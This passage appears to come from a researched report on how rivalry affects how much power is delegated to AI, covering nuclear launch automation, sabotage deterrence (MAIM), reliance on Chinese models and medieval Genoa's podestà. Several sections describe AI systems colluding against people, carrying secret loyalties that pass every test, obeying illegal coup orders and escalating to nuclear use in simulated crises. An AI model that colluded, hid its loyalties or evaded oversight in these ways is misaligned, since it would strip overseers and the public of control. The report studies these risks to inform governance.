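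Removing the switch would make Kennedy's threat more convincing but also more dangerous. On 25 October 1962, the US Navy let the Soviet tanker *Bucharest* through the blockade. Software with a simple rule would have fired on it. The programmers could have made an exception for tankers, but then Khrushchev could have tried hiding weapons in one. *AI and International Stability* (2021), from the Washington think tank CNAS, notes that people can follow a broad order such as defending a territorial claim without starting a war, whereas the autonomous systems of the time followed their programming even when it no longer made sense. Today's AI models can interpret broad orders much better. That makes them safer but less useful as a commitment, because a rival may hope to persuade them to make an exception.

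Even a threat that met all three conditions could end in disaster if both sides made one. *The Cuban Missile Crisis, 1962* says Kennedy was keenly aware of the danger of leaving Khrushchev no way to back down, and warns that a blockade could push both sides into rigid positions. If Khrushchev had sent autonomous escorts with orders to break through, neither leader could have stopped the first battle.

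### Do automated threats work better?

Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether people take a nuclear threat more seriously when a machine would carry it out. In September 2023, they asked 800 British adults to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and that Vladimir Putin had threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft there. Half were told that Putin would make the final decision, and the other half that an AI system would launch automatically.

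The people who read about the automated threat put the chance of a nuclear launch about 12 percentage points higher. Twenty per cent of them strongly opposed defying Putin, compared with 11 per cent of the others. A second survey, of about 1,060 people, left out the statement that a computer would have the final say. People still found the automated threat more believable, but it no longer had a statistically significant effect on their willingness to defy it.

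The researchers then surveyed 117 British members of parliament in October 2024. The MPs put the chance of a launch at about 39 per cent whether Putin or a computer would decide, but they were about 9 points less likely to support defying the automated threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimate for the computer, because nobody can bargain with it, or may have thought that backing down would be easier to justify to voters.

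The surveys largely assumed the conditions for a successful commitment. Participants read that British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed that the automated system was switched on. A real Russian government would have to make its enemies believe that, so the results probably overstate what it would gain. The government would also have to accept the risk of an accidental launch, which the public in the first survey rated about 13 points higher with automation, although automation made no significant difference to the MPs' ratings.

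A believable threat can also lead to more wars. *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues, 2026) models a state defending something a challenger wants. If the state makes backing down damaging enough to itself, it will fight even when it does not much value what it is defending. This deters some challengers, but others attack anyway, and the state then fights wars it would otherwise have avoided by giving way.

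They propose binding the state's signals instead, while leaving it free to decide whether to fight. A state normally has to show its determination through something expensive, such as a large military exercise, because a bluffing state would copy anything cheap. A law or an algorithm could instead fix in advance which signal the state will send, depending on how much it turns out to value the prize. A bluffing state could then no longer copy a determined state's signal, so a cheap signal would be enough. When the state cannot make backing down harmful enough to itself to rule out bluffing, this arrangement leaves it better off and makes war less likely. However, the challenger still has to trust that nobody has tampered with the algorithm.

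*AI Arms and Influence* (2026) reports a similar danger in simulated nuclear crises between AI models, and concludes that credibility can encourage aggression. Two copies of Claude, the pair with the most credible threats, used nuclear weapons by the fourth turn, and their game ended on the seventh. But two copies of GPT-5.2, whose threats were also highly credible, played for 40 turns, and two copies of Gemini, whose threats had little credibility, used nuclear weapons on the first turn. These three pairings show that credible threats do not guarantee restraint, but they are too few to show that credibility causes escalation.

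### Who could launch nuclear weapons

Nuclear powers had to decide how far to delegate launch authority long before modern AI existed. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, US presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan gave military commanders authority to launch in various circumstances, mainly out of worry that a Soviet attack might kill the president or cut him off from his forces. Hill and Gerras (2024) recount that American leaders in the same period tried to calm public fears by promising that every decision to launch would have a "human in the loop". Delegating to commanders was consistent with this promise, since the human did not have to be the president.

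The Soviet Union went further with a system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand". Based on interviews with former Soviet officers, Horowitz and colleagues describe how it was supposed to work. Leaders would switch it on in a crisis. A network of light, radiation, seismic and pressure sensors would look for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If it detected one, the system would check whether it could still communicate with the military's General Staff. If no order to stop arrived within a set time, between about 15 minutes and an hour, Perimeter would transfer launch authority to duty officers in an underground bunker. They could then launch rockets that would fly over the country and transmit launch codes to the missile silos. Former officials disagree about how automatic the system was, and some say the Soviet Union never put it into service.

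*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) presents Perimeter as a credible commitment that would have been hard to undo once triggered. But the Soviet Union kept the system secret from the United States, so it could not have deterred an American attack. Former officers told interviewers that its purpose was to influence Soviet leaders. On their account, a leader who saw warnings of a possible American attack and feared losing all his missiles would have been under pressure to launch them immediately. By switching on Perimeter, he could delegate the decision to retaliate and wait to learn whether the attack was real, knowing that his forces would retaliate even if he died.

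That time could matter a great deal. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system signaled that five American missiles were incoming. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, thought there was only an even chance that the attack was real, and he correctly reported a malfunction.

Both superpowers wanted retaliation to be certain but also feared an unauthorised launch. From the early 1960s, the United States fitted many weapons with permissive action links, coded locks that stop a crew from arming a weapon until a higher command sends the code. Kennedy ordered them for American weapons in Europe in 1962, partly because many were stationed with allied forces. American missile submarines went without such locks for decades because an enemy attack might prevent a code from reaching a submerged crew. According to a report for the Institute for Security and Technology (2020), the head of state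 alone appeared to have the authority to order a nuclear strike in practically every nuclear-armed country.

Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studies nuclear accidents, calls this problem the always-never dilemma, because a nuclear force must always be ready to launch on command but must never launch without a command. Fear of a rival encourages a government to delegate launch authority so that its forces can retaliate even if an attack destroys the capital, but the government also has reason to keep control central because it fears accidents, thieves and disobedient officers. This explains why the superpowers could both delegate and restrict launch authority in the same years.

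The appeal of automating retaliation depended largely on how vulnerable a government thought its forces and communications were. If enough submarines are sure to survive a first strike, and orders can still reach them, a leader can wait and has little need for a system like Perimeter. Horowitz and colleagues expect governments that doubt their ability to retaliate to accept more risk from automation. They note that Chinese officials worry more about missing a real attack than about a false alarm, while American officials worry more about false alarms. Two equally hostile governments could therefore make opposite choices about automation. Rendall and colleagues suggest that automated launch decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground.

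Rivalry inside a country can also encourage automation. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that a government afraid of a coup might automate its nuclear forces so that a few trusted people could control them without relying on the rest of the military.

AI could make delegation more attractive even if countries did not become more hostile. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* warns that better tracking of submarines and mobile missile launchers could undermine confidence in a state's ability to retaliate. Kimball wrote in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (September 2026) that the United States, China and Russia were all trying to upgrade their arsenals to close what they saw as gaps in deterrence.

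### Pledges to keep people in control

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping jointly affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* (last reviewed in July 2026), the Trump administration said in May 2026 that it would keep a human in the loop "in all cases". Congress had already written a similar principle into the defence act for 2025. China restated its support for human control of weapons in a white paper in November 2025, and Russia, Britain, France, India and Pakistan have made similar statements.

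However, the Arms Control Association found that the major nuclear powers have no agreed definitions and no active talks on how to enforce the principle. *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025), from the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, also found that states lack a shared understanding of human control. New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* says the Biden–Xi statement was easy to make because national leaders are unlikely to want to give up the decision to use nuclear weapons anyway.

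The pledges face the same difficulty as Kennedy's imaginary blockade. Each government can read the other's statement, but it cannot check who or what would make the decision during a war. The Biden–Xi statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, while the American pledge of May 2026 also covers the information that reaches the president. Perimeter might have satisfied the narrower wording, because officers in the bunker would still have made the final decision. But with their leaders silent and their instruments detecting nuclear explosions, they might have had little real choice.

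### Using agents to keep a promise

Delegation can also help people cooperate if it stops them from breaking a promise later. *Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines* (Celso de Melo, Stacy Marsella and Jonathan Gratch, 2019) reports five experiments with about 1,200 participants. In the main task, groups of four people imagined travelling by car, and each decided whether to run the air conditioning, which made that person more comfortable but harmed the shared environment. People who programmed an autonomous car in advance cooperated more than those who decided as they went along. The researchers found that programming made people think less about the immediate reward and more about the wider consequences, so part of the increase in cooperation may have come from planning ahead rather than from being unable to change course.

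*Delegation to Artificial Agents Fosters Prosocial Behaviors in the Collective Risk Dilemma* (Elias Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2022) used a game in which groups of six people had to avoid a shared loss. Each player started with 40 units of money and could put 0, 2 or 4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reached 120, everyone kept what they had left. Otherwise, each player had a 90 per cent chance of losing it. If everyone gave 2 each round, the group would reach the target and each player would keep 20. If nobody gave anything, each would keep 4 on average. But a player who gave nothing while the others reached the target would keep all 40.

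Some participants played for themselves, and others chose or programmed an agent that played all ten rounds for them. Cooperation and group success were higher when people delegated. The researchers argue that the agents worked as commitment devices. A person who sees others giving nothing may feel betrayed and stop contributing, or may be tempted to leave the contributing to others, whereas an agent with a fixed strategy keeps following it. The benefit was smaller in groups that mixed people and agents, and participants wrongly expected agents to contribute less than people would.

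These experiments used simple programs, and the results may not carry over to AI agents that can revise their plans. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that a small number of agents that always cooperate can stabilise cooperation among people, but treats the overall effect of delegation on cooperation and honesty as an open question. Unlike rival states, the participants could also rely on the experimenters to run every agent exactly as its owner had programmed it, and nobody could secretly replace an agent halfway through the game.

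## How rivalry can limit the power given to AI

Rivals can also limit how much power the other side gives to AI. A parliament can refuse to pay for a president's AI, and a state can attack the data centre where its enemy is training AI. Some of these checks reduce the total power delegated to AI. More often they only make that power less concentrated, and they may even do so by giving AI as a whole more to decide.

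### Vetoes

James Madison made the classic case for using rivalry to restrain power. In *Federalist* 51, a 1788 essay defending the proposed US Constitution, he argued that to stop one branch of government from taking over the others, officials in each branch need the legal means and a personal motive to resist. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition," he wrote. An ambitious senator will defend the Senate's powers because they are also his own. Madison thought that dividing power between the states and the national government would give further protection. He also expected a large country to contain so many competing interests that a majority would rarely unite to oppress everyone else.

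The same arrangement could keep a government from handing everything to one AI. Suppose a president wants a single system to run the police, the tax office and the courts' caseload, and needs the consent of three other bodies. If each has an independent 50 per cent chance of agreeing, the plan has only a 12.5 per cent chance of succeeding. The three bodies might refuse just to protect their own authority, even if they don't understand AI or care about its dangers.

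However, vetoes protect whatever arrangement already exists. If the AI is already running and removing it requires the consent of the same three bodies, the chance of removing it is also 12.5 per cent. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) describes how an AI system can become hard to remove without any formal grant of power. Once an organisation adopts the system, it redesigns its procedures around the system's output, its staff learn to work with the system, and it buys other software that depends on the system. Removing the system then becomes very disruptive.

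Parra-Orlandoni and her co-authors propose extending Madison's design by treating some AI systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside the people, the state and businesses, with checks and balances among all four. In their view, a system counts as an actor if others have to plan around its decisions and cannot easily bypass or override them, as when a bank freezes an account because its fraud software raised an alarm. They do not claim that AI is conscious or deserves legal rights. Presumably, AI would restrain governments and companies as well as be restrained by them. That might spread power more evenly, but it would also give AI some authority that it would not otherwise have.

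Madison's method also does little to limit delegation within a single branch. A legislature may block a president's AI and still let its own AI draft every bill. If each branch does the same, no single system rules the country, but people decide much less than before. The branches are also less likely to block each other if one party controls them all, or if they agree that a foreign rival leaves no time to argue.

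Some writers on AI safety apply the principle to the whole world. They argue that a hostile or defective AI is dangerous only if it has a lot of power, so the safest course is to make sure that no system, person or small group ever has enough to dominate everyone else. They accept that this would be less efficient, much as democracy is often slower than dictatorship. Another drawback is that dividing power among more competitors creates more teams that might race one another. Somebody also has to stop any system that starts to gather power, and a single AI strong enough to police all the others would itself be the concentration of power that the proposal is meant to prevent.

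### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

States can restrain each other through threats, even without a common constitution. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that great powers will sabotage any rival's attempt to dominate the world through AI. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

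The argument starts from the military value of superintelligence. A state that alone possessed it might invent new weapons faster than other states could counter them, and might even find a way to defeat a nuclear strike. Rivals could not trust a state's promise to use this power peacefully, so they would spy on its AI projects and disable any that seemed close to success, by cyberattack if possible and by bombing data centres if necessary. A state that expected this response would have much less reason to try to build superintelligence.

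Hendrycks and his co-authors most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without people and design their own successors. This is a form of delegation. If the threat of sabotage worked, it would limit the complete handover of AI research to AI, as well as preventing one state's AI from dominating. It would not limit the use of AI in banks, ministries or armies, and supporters of MAIM want saboteurs to spare data centres that only run consumer services.

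Wildeford and Delaney object in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that states would struggle to tell when a rival had crossed the line. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but AI improves in small steps, and no single step may seem worth a war. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that a huge number of AIs doing research by themselves would be a clear enough line. They add that a threat can work without a precise line, since nobody knows exactly how destructive a cyberattack would have to be for the United States to respond with nuclear weapons.

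It may still be hard to tell whether a rival has crossed the line they propose, because that depends on who has real authority inside the rival's laboratory. A spy might learn that a scientist must approve every experiment the AI suggests, but not whether she reads the proposals before she signs.

### Detection and attribution

Like Katzke and Futerman, MAIM's supporters expect the data centres behind such a project to be easy to find. Hendrycks and Khoja add that the centres are too large and hot to put underground easily, and that a capable state could steal secrets from most AI companies because their security is lax.

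AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that counting chips and buildings is not enough to judge a rival's progress in AI. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that had needed far less money and equipment than comparable American models, and senior US officials said it had surprised them. A state could also overestimate a rival, for example by concluding that chips stockpiled for an ordinary cloud computing service were meant for building superintelligence.

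False alarms could easily outnumber real ones. Suppose that one in 20 large Chinese computing projects is a real bid for dominance, and that American intelligence flags 90 per cent of the real bids and 10 per cent of the harmless projects. Out of 1,000 projects, it would flag 45 of the 50 real bids and 95 harmless projects, so about two alarms in three would be false. These numbers are invented, but the same problem arises whenever real bids are rare and the signs of them are ambiguous.

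Another critic, David Abecassis, argues that an intelligence recursion might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that, according to most projections, it would take months to years. If the warning time were only days, a government might be tempted to let software decide when to launch the sabotage. An arrangement intended to stop countries from delegating too much to AI would then have led a government to delegate a decision that could start a war.

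Critics and supporters also disagree about whether MAIM requires states to know who carried out an act of sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney warn that AI could imitate another country's methods and coding style. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) also predicts that confident attribution will become impossible. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that attribution doesn't matter, because MAIM relies on stopping a project rather than on punishing its owner.

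That reply is reasonable on its own, but it fits badly with another part of their plan. They want states to begin with mild sabotage and escalate, so that the early attacks serve as a warning to the rival to change course. An anonymous attack is not a clear warning, because the victim might mistake it for an equipment fault, or blame the wrong country and retaliate against it.

### Whether the threat would stop anyone

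Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, question whether a state would give in to the threat of sabotage even if it believed it. Their objection, as Hendrycks and Khoja report it, is that the state loses its project whether it stops or is sabotaged, so it risks little more by carrying on. Suppose superintelligence is worth 100 to a state and sabotage would succeed 80 per cent of the time. Continuing is then worth 20 on average, and stopping is worth nothing. The threat deters the state only if the attempt would bring other losses worth more than 20, such as the loss of expensive data centres or the risk of a war.

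Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage would be useful even against a state that refused to stop. In this example, it would cut the chance of success to 20 per cent. The state would also have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres, leaving less for research.

A country considering sabotage may also hesitate, for fear of retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney note that in 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Suppose China thinks an American project has a 50 per cent chance of giving the United States a dominance that would do China 100 units of harm. An attack that works 80 per cent of the time would prevent 40 units of harm on average. If the attack also had a 10 per cent chance of starting a war that did China 500 units of harm, the expected harm from war would be 50, and China should hold back. With these numbers, it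 should attack only if it put the chance of American dominance above 62.5 per cent. So the threat of sabotage may be a weak deterrent while a project looks speculative, and then become dangerous very quickly as the project nears success.

Some analysts fear that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) would make war more likely. In the game-theoretic models of RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, the possibility of pre-emptive strikes strengthens the incentive to compete and makes the situation less stable. Hendrycks and Khoja think any race to superintelligence would create these dangers, with or without MAIM. They think states will be tempted to attack each other's projects anyway, and that it is better to have agreed warnings and inspections in place when that temptation arises.

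*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that deterrence can buy time to make AI safer, but expects deterrence to be temporary because hardware and algorithms will keep improving. It also argues that deterrence could make AI itself more dangerous. To police its rivals without falling behind, a state would want AI that strongly favours its own side, and building AI this way might encourage it to seek power.

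Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, would rather reduce how much a state would lose if its rival built AGI first. They want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to prepare defences against AI-enabled weapons. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, recommends mutual restraint and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Some of this advice conflicts with MAIM, which depends on data centres remaining vulnerable. A state can't easily protect its AI industry from attack while also reassuring its rivals that they could still destroy its most dangerous projects.

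### Distrust of AI built by the other side

A faction might also limit a rival's power by refusing to use the rival's AI. Few governments would let software from an enemy state direct their armies. If every faction refused its rivals' systems, no single AI could serve the whole world.

A congressional investigation in 2026 provides a partial test of whether rivalry limits the power given to AI. In November, the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party reported that companies across the American economy already widely used Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, adapt and run on their own computers (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). The investigation found that companies used these models because they were cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best American ones.

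IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) describes three companies' use of Chinese models. Each day, Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models to help with about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts and to summarise roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. The delivery company DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models. Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on one from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and the public found out only when an independent developer identified the underlying model.

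So hostility between two governments does not necessarily keep their companies apart. DoorDash's most important rivals are other delivery companies, and competing with them favours using the cheapest model that does the job. If Chinese models contained a hidden danger, much of the harm would fall on the United States as a whole. In *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), cybersecurity expert Mark Montgomery says that companies will always ignore security in pursuit of lower costs.

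Something similar happened with telephone networks. In 2012, the House Intelligence Committee warned that equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE threatened American networks. Small and rural carriers kept buying the equipment because it was affordable and worked well, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it.

Distrust also depends on knowing where a system came from. A Cursor customer who wanted to avoid Chinese AI could not have done so without knowing what Composer 2 was built on. The chairmen propose an "AI bill of materials" that would list the models in a product for buyers.

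Running a Chinese model on American servers removes one reason for distrust, because customers' data is much less likely to reach China. It also prevents the Chinese developer from switching the model off. But the model may still have hidden flaws in its behaviour, and the committees warn that ordinary tests may miss them. Some systems would also still be hard to replace. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months, although it could abandon most of its other uses of Chinese models almost immediately.

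Distrust between the two countries may still reduce how much Chinese AI American companies use. The investigation doesn't rule this out, because the committees examined companies that they knew or suspected were using Chinese models and did not count those that had avoided them. The uses that the committees described also give the models limited authority. For example, a bad summary of a complaint about a holiday flat is unlikely to endanger anyone.

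Distrust may matter more when the stakes are higher. The chairmen want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and high-risk operations in critical infrastructure, but they did not call for a ban on all private use. IANS reports that one Chinese military project, meant for an isolated network, specified models from four domestic companies. This is consistent with distrust of foreign AI, but a military might also choose domestic models because they are easier to buy and adapt.

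Even where distrust has an effect, it mainly makes delegation to AI less concentrated. The chairmen's first recommendation is to build American open-weight models that can compete with Chinese ones. If that succeeded, Airbnb would presumably replace Qwen with an American model, and AI would still answer its guests. Total delegation could even rise if companies that had avoided Chinese models started using the American ones.

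### Rival AIs that watch each other

If different factions own powerful AIs, those AIs might keep each other in check. *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others, describes a well-known example of what might happen if they don't. People build superhuman AI by 2027, and by 2030 the result is either something like utopia or the destruction of humanity. *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025) republishes a reply by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum.

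Buterin objected that the scenario lets the leading AI become vastly more powerful while everyone else's defences hardly improve. He reasoned that by the time AI can design a deadly virus, other people's AI should have helped them detect and treat new diseases. People could also have their own AI assistants to warn them when an extremely persuasive AI tries to manipulate them. On this view, a world with many capable AIs controlled by different people is safer than one that relies on a single well-behaved AI.

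Whether this balance can last depends on how AI improves. Buterin told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that if all AIs grow exponentially, their relative power stays the same. Suppose one AI has a power of 100 and its rival 80, and both double every year. After five years they have 3,200 and 2,560, so the leader is still 25 per cent ahead.

The lead widens if more powerful AIs also improve at a faster rate. Suppose each AI's annual growth rate is one thousandth of its power, so the leader starts at 10 per cent a year and the follower at 8. With continuous growth, their powers after *t* years are

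100/(1 − 0.1*t*) and 80/(1 − 0.08*t*).

After five years the leader has 200 and the follower about 133; after nine years, they have 1,000 and about 286. Buterin's worst case is a sudden leap, such as an invention that multiplies computing power a hundredfold. Whoever made it first could use it to find all the other improvements before anyone else.

Even a stable balance of power limits only how concentrated power is, not how much of it people give to AI overall. People who rely on AI to detect another AI's attacks have given it a job they can't do themselves and may not be able to check. The more this kind of defence succeeds, the more authority AI as a whole is likely to have.

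### Whether rival AIs would side with people

The balance also fails if the AIs cooperate against people. In the disastrous ending of *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese AIs negotiate on behalf of their governments, agree on a joint successor that is supposed to keep the peace, and design it to serve their own goals.

*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* argues that AIs would not need to like each other to ally against people. It compares people to a tribe whose land two rival industrial nations want to colonise. A clever member of the tribe tries to play one nation against the other, but the nations understand each other better than she understands either, and they meet far more often. Each uses her offers to bargain with the other, until they agree to divide the land. Powerful AIs might likewise exchange thousands of proposals while a human official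 was still reading the first. They might also be able to inspect each other's code to confirm that a promise was genuine, which people could not do.

People would have some advantages too. A plot fails if even one participant reveals it. If ten AIs are plotting and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of informing on the others, there is about a 65 per cent chance that at least one will. People could encourage informers with rewards backed by courts and contracts. An AI planning to break the law would have more trouble convincing its fellow plotters that it would keep its word.

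But the ten AIs may not be independent. If they are all copies of one model, they will probably all inform or all keep quiet, and the chance of a warning could be close to 10 per cent. It can be hard to tell whether two products share an origin, as Composer 2 shows, so a government that bought its AI from ten suppliers might still get ten versions of the same model.

Officials would also have to decide which informers to believe. The AIs of hostile states might accuse each other constantly, whether or not the accusations were true. If the AIs were much cleverer than the people judging them, a guilty one might explain away the evidence. People might also refuse to reward informers enough, or might not expect their own government to keep its promise.

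One reader of *A Common-Sense Case* objected that the AIs would not all be on one side. Some would at least partly share human aims and could join people against the rest, as the Allies joined together against the Axis in the Second World War. This is a good reason to think that AIs would not inevitably unite against people. But people would have AI allies only if some AIs had acceptable goals, so rivalry between AIs cannot replace the work of giving them such goals.

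### Leaders who fear their own subordinates

Conflict inside a faction can limit delegation too. A general with enough authority to win a war also has enough to stage a coup. The political scientist Caitlin Talmadge describes how Saddam Hussein, fearing his own officers, kept tight control over his commanders in the early years of the war with Iran that began in 1980. He gave them more freedom later in the war because he had more reason to fear defeat.

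AI could let such a ruler avoid this choice. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) points out that even dictators now depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, any of whom may refuse an order. Robots and software able to do all their work might obey one person without question. Forethought was writing about AI much more capable than any that existed in April 2025, but thought it plausible within five or ten years.

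An illegal order is hard to carry out if many people have to agree to it. If it must pass through ten officers, each with a 20 per cent chance of refusing, all ten will comply only about 11 per cent of the time. Copies of one AI in all ten posts would probably make the same decision, so with the same 20 per cent chance of refusal, the order would get through about 80 per cent of the time. A leader who fears disobedience therefore has a reason to replace people with AI even if it does the work no better. Doing so increases total delegation and concentrates power in the leader's hands.

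Rivalry with other countries can give a leader a good excuse to demand that military AI obey him. In one of Forethought's scenarios, tension with a foreign power leads a military to buy robots in a hurry, and the head of state insists that the robots obey him as commander-in-chief. The developers train them to follow both the law and his orders without making clear which comes first, and in some situations the robots obey illegal orders that could enable a coup. Forethought doesn't expect military AI to be blindly loyal by default, because many people will press for it to obey the law, but it worries that a determined leader could overcome that pressure.

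The leader may also have reason to distrust the AI. Forethought warns that someone could build a system with a secret loyalty, which would pass every test and later obey someone else. It considers the heads of AI companies the most likely to do this, especially once AI has replaced the employees who might have noticed. A president who understood the danger might decide that officers he could watch and promote were safer than robots from a company he did not control. A leader who fears disloyalty will thus favour whichever he trusts more, people or AI. Better methods of detecting secret loyalties would protect the public from hidden plots, but they could also remove a leader's main reason for keeping human soldiers.

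Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several independent suppliers and never let one person direct enough of it to seize power. It also wants AI companies to build systems that refuse to help with a coup. These measures would restore some of the independence lost when one model fills every post, although they would not put people back in those posts. A supplier might also resist a government's demands, as Anthropic did in its dispute with the Pentagon. But Forethought accepts that a powerful leader might remove many of these safeguards while taking control.

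A leader's supporters have their own reasons to defend such safeguards. Once AI can do their jobs, a successful coup leader can replace even the generals and ministers who helped him. An officer who cares only about his career should therefore oppose an army of robots that answers to one man. Madison wanted every official to have this kind of personal motive, but the officer can act on it only while the leader still needs him.

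## Divided factions that turn to an outsider

A faction can keep power from its rivals by giving it to an outsider. Sometimes both sides accept a neutral arbiter because each would rather obey a stranger than its enemy. In other conflicts, one side invites a strong ally to help defeat the other. Either way, the outsider may gain authority that a united people would have kept.

### The podestà of Genoa

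Many Italian cities in the Middle Ages hired a podestà, an official from another city who governed for a fixed term. Avner Greif's *Building a State* uses game theory and medieval records to explain how the office worked in Genoa. Two clans, the Manecianos and the Carmadinos, had the most ships, soldiers and money there. For decades each was strong enough to deter the other, and after 1154 they also cooperated out of fear of the German emperor. When that threat faded in 1164, civil war broke out between them, and it resumed in 1189.

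In 1194, a new emperor, Henry VI, demanded Genoese ships for an attack on Sicily. The Carmadinos refused to contribute under a government that the Manecianos dominated, and threatened to set up their own. The emperor's agent then proposed that a podestà rule the city, and both clans accepted. This first podestà was hardly neutral, since the emperor hoped to control Genoa through him. But the podestà died during the campaign, and the Genoese chose his successor without asking the emperor. They defied the emperor's threats and kept the office for their own purposes.

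The podestà commanded the city's forces, judged its disputes and ran its administration, usually for one year. A council drawn from the different districts chose him, so that no clan could control the choice. The city paid him generously, and he brought his own judges and soldiers. Neither he nor his close relatives could socialise with the Genoese, marry them, buy property or do business in the city. Because each clan dominated its own neighbourhood, he moved from one quarter to another until the city built him a residence. At the end of his term he had to stay for 15 days while auditors examined his conduct and fined him for any breach of the rules. Then he and his soldiers had to leave and could not return for several years.

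### Why the clans could trust him

These rules made it hard for a clan to befriend the podestà. Greif argues that the podestà never used his soldiers to seize the city because he was too weak. Suppose each clan has a military strength of 10 and the podestà has 4. If he tries to take over, either clan can defeat him. But if one clan attacks the other, he can join the defender, so the attacker faces a combined strength of 14 and can't expect to win.

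The podestà could also side with the attackers and give them a strength of 14, but he could not trust them to pay a large bribe. Once they controlled Genoa, they would never pay him more than it would cost to fight him, and fighting a force of 4 would not cost much. As long as his salary was higher than that, he did better by staying honest. A stronger podestà could have extracted a larger reward, so his weakness made him harder to corrupt as well as less dangerous.

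The podestà also had a career to protect. Many cities hired podestàs, and a man who kept the peace in one could hope for a post in another. Genoa had to keep its promises to him too, because it recruited from only a handful of cities, and their assemblies heard his contract read aloud.

Historians have offered simpler explanations. Vito Vitale thought the podestà was only a professional administrator and that the clans kept the peace because they profited from cooperation. But Greif points out that cooperation had been profitable before 1194 too, and the clans had fought anyway. Others credit the podestà's military power, but this leaves unclear why no podestà in Genoa ever tried to become dictator. Greif's account explains both facts, and the city's rules match what his model requires.

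Genoa was peaceful in 1195 for the first time in many years. Its long-distance trade grew by at least 6 per cent a year between 1191 and 1214, compared with 3 per cent over the previous three decades. The podestà wasn't responsible for all of this growth, since trade was expanding across northern Italy, but Genoa would have struggled to benefit if its factions had still been fighting.

The podestà could tip the balance only while the clans were about equally strong. If one clan's strength grew to 15 and the other's stayed at 10, adding his 4 to the weaker side would no longer match the stronger. Each clan therefore kept arming itself and fortifying its houses, and the podestà had no reason to stop them. Meanwhile, the city's growing wealth made control of it more valuable. This weakness took more than a century to destroy the system, which had collapsed by 1339. Genoa went through 39 revolts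 and civil wars in the next 200 years.

A city's podestà was not always neutral. Pisa's first, appointed in 1190, served on behalf of the emperor, and the Visconti, a powerful local clan, then took control of the office. Pisa began to appoint outsiders only after a war between the Visconti and their rivals in 1237.

### Divided governments and independent courts

Studies of modern governments seem to disagree about whether conflict leads politicians to delegate more. In *Delegating Powers* (1999), David Epstein and Sharyn O'Halloran examined more than 250 major American laws passed after the Second World War. They measured how much authority each law gave the executive branch and how tightly it restricted that authority. They found that Congress gave the executive less discretion when the president belonged to the opposing party.

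In their explanation, legislators delegate because specialised agencies know more than they do about subjects such as air safety or banking. But the agencies may pursue the president's aims instead of the legislators'. The further apart those aims are, the more reason Congress has to write the details itself, even if it writes them badly.

The insurance theory of courts appears to support the opposite conclusion. Tom Ginsburg, in *Judicial Review in New Democracies* (2003), argues that politicians who fear losing the next election will want strong, independent judges to protect them in opposition. In South Korea in 1987, no party could be sure of winning, and the politicians agreed on a powerful constitutional court. In Taiwan, where one party dominated the move to democracy, the court started out weaker.

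As an example of this insurance, suppose that without an independent court, the party in power gets 100 and the party out of power loses 50, perhaps because the government prosecutes opposition leaders. With a court, the governing party gets 80 and the opposition loses nothing. A party with an even chance of holding office expects 25 without the court and 40 with it, so it should want the court. A party with a 90 per cent chance expects 85 without the court and 72 with it, so it should not. With these numbers, both parties want the court only if neither has more than about a 71 per cent chance of winning.

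Even then, the winning party will be tempted to ignore the court while in office. In a 2003 article on the political foundations of judicial review, Matthew Stephenson showed that parties can resist this temptation if elections stay competitive, if the parties care enough about the future, and if the judges are moderate enough for both sides to accept. He also found that countries with more political competition tended to have more independent courts.

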